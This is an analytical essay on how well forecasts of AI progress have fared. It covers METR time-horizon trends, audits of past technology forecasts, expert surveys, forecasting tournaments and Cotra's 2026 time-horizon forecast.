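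Suppose AI's odds of solving a problem had risen by a constant percentage each month between those two scores and then kept rising at the same rate. The score would have followed this path:

| Months after launch | Score | Gain over three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | – |
| 3 | 18% | 13 points |
| 6 | 48% | 30 points |
| 9 | 79% | 31 points |
| 12 | 94% | 15 points |
| 15 | 98.5% | 4 points |
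| 18 | 99.6% | 1 point |

The odds grow steadily, but the score follows an S-curve that inflects after about six months. A logistic curve fitted to these scores would correctly level off at 100%, but only because that is the test's maximum score. METR designed the time horizon partly to avoid this problem, since hours have no maximum. But someone still has to write and time the longer tasks, which becomes slow and expensive when each one takes a person weeks.

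### Checkable tasks and tasks that need judgement

Most of the tests with fast-rising scores have answers that a computer can check, which also makes their tasks well suited to reinforcement learning. AI systems may therefore improve faster on these tests than on work where success is hard to define or takes years to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

Epoch AI's comparison supports this. The three records that sped up mostly measured programming and mathematics. The exception was WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems in which a system gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their systems for such conditions. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning systems, too few to rule out an acceleration that it failed to detect.

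METR's November update added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. Naam extrapolated current horizons from METR's scale, using a capability index, and compared them with the companies' internal figures. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap shows that a horizon from one set of tasks can be a poor guide to another. It doesn't prove that METR's measurements are wrong, because real projects are messier than test tasks and the companies measured different work in different ways.

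For a milestone forecast, the size of this gap matters less than whether it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI improves at both kinds of work at METR's latest rate, judgement-heavy work will stay 18 months behind. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, which would make the delay longer for more distant milestones.

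The next table gives the dates when the horizons on checkable work and judgement-heavy work would each reach 160 hours, assuming that in November 2026 the first is 40 hours and the second is 32 times shorter.

| Kind of work | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Date of a 160-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 40 hours | 3.6 months | June 2027 |
| Judgement-heavy, same pace | 1.25 hours | 3.6 months | December 2028 |
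| Judgement-heavy, slower pace | 1.25 hours | 7 months | December 2030 |

An AI system that could write and test any program might need only the skills in the top row. One that replaced a whole research team would also have to decide which questions were worth studying, so its arrival would depend on progress in the slower kind of work. Better methods for training judgement could close the gap early, but the test-design task cannot yet show whether that is happening. If every system scores zero, nearly useful designs and hopeless ones get the same result, and there is no growth rate to extrapolate.

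## How long-range predictions and expert surveys have scored

When a test gives no growth rate to extrapolate, forecasters have to rely on expert judgement. Researchers have audited several collections of old technology forecasts to see how often such judgement was right. The reported success rates range from 14% to 76%, and much of the difference comes from what each audit counted as a success.

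### Audits of old forecasts

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the year 2000. For Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), eight judges from science and industry rated each forecast on a five-point scale, with the top two grades reserved for innovations that had materialised. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was at least the second-highest, and about 45% met this standard. Cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business were among the best-rated forecasts, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were accurate, compared with fewer than half in each of the other fields.

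Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, infers their confidence from a second list, of 25 innovations they called less likely. They gave those odds of up to five to one in favour (83%), so they must have thought each of the first 100 was even more likely.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts of the technology that armies would have by about 2020. The forecasts came from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, with partial credit for those partly right. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

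Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test. A forecast passed only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon before or after the year it named. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer ones did.

Suppose someone forecast in 1996 that a weapon would exist by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti's judges would have given the forecast full marks, but it would have failed under the stricter rule, which required the weapon to appear between 2013 and 2027. The military audit measures whether a technology was available by the forecast date, while the stricter rule measures how well forecasters predicted when it would become available.

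Fye and colleagues found that experts produced the most forecasts that came true at some point, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates. But quantitative methods need a data series, so forecasters may have used them mainly for steadily improving technologies, which are easier to date.

The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. In an earlier post, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser's impression was that futurists judge feasibility well but are often too optimistic about dates. The nanotechnology forecasts whose dates have passed fit that impression, but they are a much smaller sample.

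### What these scores cannot show

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Kott and Perconti left out the vaguest statements, so their 0.76 applies only to forecasts with fairly clear wording.

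Judges also differ on how accurate a forecaster has been. Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that molecular assembly would be in wide use by the 2020s, has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. Strict grading of a published list of his predictions puts the figure at 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scores 3% on similar grading. Some programmers and software executives have scored much higher, but they were included in the comparison because someone remembered them as having been right.

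Few audits have a baseline to show how hard the forecasts were. A 1981 study of mental health care allows a rough comparison with guessing, because it predicted that 9 of 18 developments would happen by 2011 and that the other 9 would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin for each prediction would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time.

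The military score also combines forecasts from people who disagreed. One forecast was that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another was that no ground or air platform would have a laser weapon, so they could not both receive full marks. Kott and Perconti consider it a far more serious limitation that they scored only technologies someone had predicted. If ten important technologies appeared and the forecasters had listed only three of them, those three forecasts could still receive a perfect score.

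Scoring forecasts before they are due causes a subtler bias. If a milestone forecast for 2050 arrives sooner, the forecast was too late, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2050 has passed. People who score long-range forecasts early will therefore tend to find that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress.

### Whether computing is easier to forecast

Albright thinks the computing forecasts succeeded because computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. The difference in the military audit is unlikely to be luck. A gap that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time if a score of 0.5 counts as correct, and about 3.5% of the time if it counts as wrong.

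A visible trend can't be the whole explanation. By 1967 the airspeed record had been climbing for six decades, but it has risen only about 6% since. Aircraft engines were close to a temperature limit. Computing was much further from its limits, since even today's logic gates use at least 35,000 times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. A trend probably helps most when the nearest limit is many doublings away. The military scores are consistent with this. The lowest average, 0.50, was for direct-fire weapons, which included lasers and electromagnetic guns, and these had no comparable record of steady improvement.

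Computing forecasts may have scored higher partly because of the scoring method. If a technology improves faster than expected, a forecast that it will exist "by 2020" counts as fully correct even if it arrived in 2010. Neither Albright's judges nor the Army scientists penalised forecasts for dates that were too late. Fye and colleagues did, and they still found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data did not explain why.

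### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some of them decades old. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. Around the same time, Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median estimate for a 50% chance of this was 2040–2050.

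AI Impacts has since run a series of larger surveys. In 2023, 2,778 researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The 2022 survey had put that date at 2060. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the 2023 respondents gave a much later date, 2116, for the full automation of labour. They attribute the 69-year gap partly to the time needed for deployment. But the survey asked about feasibility, not adoption, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues add that even for a single definition, the wording of the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, for example when a survey asks for the chance by a given year instead of the year when the chance reaches 50%.

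The result also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement calls. If three experts give probabilities of 10%, 20% and 90% for the same year, the average is 40% but the median is 20%.

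Some of the forecasts for narrower tasks can now be checked. Levermore (2023) scored those from the 2016 survey, which covered 32 milestones such as running a telephone banking service as well as a person. He judged that the experts had expected 9 milestones by early 2023 and that 10 had happened. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They were nearly right about how many milestones AI would reach, but only slightly better than a constant 50% at predicting which ones. Making all their dates later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and making them sooner by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29.

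That result depends on one person's grading, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded the same list, calls the task "hard and subjective". The forecasts in the next survey, in 2022, looked much worse. A reader commented on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that the experts had put several milestones about five years away. ChatGPT reached some of them within months, and AI had already reached at least one before the survey came out.

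### AI forecasts that came due in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, including experts in AI, climate and other fields, and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-range questions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table comes from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

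| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, after underestimating it in AI. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in either group did no better than a simple rule that assumes either no change or a continuation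 of the current trend.

These results also qualify the finding that computing is easier to forecast. All four AI forecasts would have counted as successes in an audit that checked whether each milestone arrived by the predicted date, because AI reached each level sooner than most people expected.

Forecasts made only a year ahead were more accurate about AI test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of them early in their careers. About half expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030.

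| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the score from 2% to 24% around the time the survey opened. Although the forecasters expected unusually fast progress, their revenue forecast was too low by almost half.

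Forecasts from a larger panel have been harder to keep up to date. Since 2025 the institute has surveyed several hundred experts about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. A single early result doesn't prove that 60% was wrong, but the panel's other forecasts also predicted progress later than it came. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median forecasts on one coding test of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030, and AI reached 33% soon after that survey closed.

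In spring 2026 the panel's median expert forecast that METR's 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

The same experts gave 2050 as their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. The question defined AGI as a system that beats a top-tenth professional at nearly all office work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100, so the panel in effect gave it half that chance, about 40%, of arriving by 2050. Readers have misread the panel's figures before. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, and a commenter pointed out that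 the question had not asked for that probability.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many such forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

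Todd published the comparison in October 2026, before forecasts for the end of the year were due. AI had already exceeded some of them, but it was too early to know which others it would fall short of. His own revenue forecast, $225 billion a year across the leading companies, may still prove too high. The early publication date biases the comparison towards finding underestimates, but it can't explain the largest errors. Todd had forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and AI had reached 94% by September.

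The *AI 2027* scenario erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, a pace at which a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. They were grading their own work, and the result depends on the comparison used. Time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model.

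Technical forecasts have also held up better than political ones. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo predicted that chatbots would reason in written notes and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations, close to the 4 × 10^25 that Meta used for Llama 3.1. Most of his forecasts about politics and culture failed.

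### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon any AI system would have by the end of the year. Extending the trend from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours gave slightly less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

The median implied a doubling about every five months. Anthropic then released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated the new model's time horizon at about 12 hours. With ten months left, even the old seven-month doubling time would have raised the horizon from 12 hours to 32.

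On 5 March Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She treated the 12-hour estimate as rough, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. AI agents had also completed some precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, which would require it to double every 3.3 months.

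Others were revising their expectations in the same direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two successive generations of models that were better than its author had expected. (SWE stands for software engineering.)

METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about 40 hours, or a working week. That is well above Cotra's January median, equal to her 80th percentile, and far below 100 hours. Unless METR measures a much longer horizon before the year ends, her January forecast will have been closer than her March correction. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

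Cotra also doubts that hours will remain a useful scale. Managers usually split a year-long project into pieces that take a few weeks, so a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of almost any length. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a project well is itself a long task.

### Professionals against AI forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too. Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with the best bots on the same questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bots trailed the professionals by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024, 9 in the fourth, 18 in the first quarter of 2025 and 20 in the second. Each figure is uncertain by about 10 points, so the widening may be noise.

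By spring 2026 bots had almost closed the gap with professional forecasters. In the contest described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professionals narrowly beat the ten best bots on 99 questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, open to everyone. He works with a company that makes one of these forecasting systems, but the rankings are public. They are also better evidence than back-tests, where information about already known outcomes can leak into the forecasts.

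The spring questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March, all had answers by May. Over a few months, most things stay as they are or follow their recent trend, which is also why simple rules based on those patterns did well in the 2022 tournament. A technology is unlikely to run into an unknown constraint in that time, but over 30 years it may run into several, and skill at forecasting the next quarter may not help anyone foresee them.

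The available evidence shows no clear link between people's short-range accuracy and their long-range predictions. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views about risks by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to surpass humans by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Short-range scores therefore give little reason to prefer either group's dates.

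Longer-range scores are scarce. Muehlhauser notes that most questions in the best-known forecasting tournament, run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, looked only one to six months ahead. An older study by Tetlock included 25-year questions, the last of which come due in 2026, but they cover topics such as elections, economic growth and defence spending. The next questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.
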